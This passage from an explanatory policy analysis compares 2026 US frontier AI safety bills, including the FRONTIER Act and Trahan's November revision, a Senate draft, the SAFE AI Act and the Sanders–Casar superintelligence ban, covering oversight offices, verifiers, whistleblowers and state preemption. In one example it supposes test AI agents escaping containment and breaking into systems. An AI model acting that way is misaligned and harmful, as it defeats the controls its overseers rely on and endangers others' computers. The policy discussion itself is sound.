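The Under Secretary would have to write several sets of rules within 180 days, license verifiers, review every developer's incident reports and settle disputes over redactions. Yet the July bill establishes the post in one line of its definitions, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. The bill provides no general budget, and its fees cover only the cost of registering developers. The June draft would at least have given the government's existing testing centre a basis in law, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

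The sponsors assume that private verifiers will do most of the technical work, but officials who lack the expertise to judge a model will also struggle to judge its verifier. The European AI Office has struggled to recruit specialists even with a staff of about 140.

The bill also lacks the whistleblower protections that the June draft had included. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises it for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Trahan's office describes the July bill as the Commerce-related part of the June draft, which may explain why the protections were dropped. The bill lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, and an employee could presumably use this channel. But the channel covers only incidents, not breaches of the commitments in a framework, and the bill does not protect the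 employee from being fired.

Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, and Targeted News Service carried her announcement that the full text would follow. The revision answers several of the objections:

- An Office of AI Security would give the Under Secretary an organisation to run.
- Corrective orders would let the government require a fix without waiting for an imminent catastrophe.
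- Developers would have to report near misses.
- Federal law would become a minimum, so that states could keep or pass stronger rules.

Corrective orders may be the most useful change, because they would let the office act on the verifiers' findings. For instance, if a verifier found that a developer could not contain its test agents, the office could order better containment before the agents broke into anything. The new office would still need money and skilled staff.

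Allowing stronger state laws removes the danger of a gap between state and federal rules, but gives up much of what the sponsors promised industry. In July, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, praised the bill for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards. OpenAI backed mandatory outside reviews in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company might be less enthusiastic about federal reviews added to California's rules.

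### Where the rival bills put the decision

Senate negotiators have discussed giving the government more power over model releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks among John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

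The senators had published no text by mid-September and had not agreed on who would run the safety tests. If the government could block a release only after proving a danger, the scheme would resemble the 1938 drug law, under which a medicine went on sale unless the FDA objected. A developer could then benefit from the government's ignorance. If the developer had to prove safety first, the scheme would be closer to the stricter 1962 drug law.

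On 16 September, a group of advocacy organisations asked Senate leaders to go further. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), called for government safety standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, so support for binding rules extended beyond groups that specialise in AI.

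Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's revision. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The design is now close to Trahan's. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said the bill would also leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The three representatives were still seeking advice on the text.

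Some senators would rely more on civil and criminal liability. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Sen. Blackburn's office, describes a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, which might not help someone who isn't a user but whose computer is destroyed by a worm. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) combines consequences for companies that hide known risks, a government scale of AI hazards, and independent examiners inside the companies, modelled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants.

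One advantage of criminal liability over damages is that an executive can go to prison even if the company cannot pay for a catastrophe. But prosecutors usually have to prove what the executive knew, so unless the law also required developers to test their models, the threat of prison could give executives another reason not to look for dangers.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would have Congress itself decide whether to allow superintelligent AI. The bill would outlaw it, along with systems that have listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's main objection is in the title of its article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Whether to build such systems is the kind of choice between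 values that Scherer assigned to legislators. But a fixed list of forbidden traits could go out of date as quickly as a compute threshold, and it might catch harmless systems while missing dangerous ones. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

| Proposal | Who decides whether a model goes ahead | State frontier laws | Latest public step |
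|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Developer, with a verifier's advice; Commerce Secretary in an emergency | Displaced in three areas | Introduced 23 July |
| Trahan's revision | Same, but the government could also order corrections | Stronger laws survive | Summary on 19 November |
| Senate draft | Government could block a release; developer could go to court | Overridden | No text by mid-September |
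| SAFE AI Act | Developer, with outside checks; government in an emergency | Stronger laws survive | Outline on 19 November |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Congress | Not the bill's main concern | Introduced in September |

### The next Congress

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed in August for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

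Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats will take the majority that month. In the House, this would give them control of the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which Trahan sits. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, would be next in line to lead it. A Democratic chair may prefer Trahan's November version, which protects state laws, to the one she and Obernolte introduced in July.

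A bill would still need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so he may object to a federal law that protects them.
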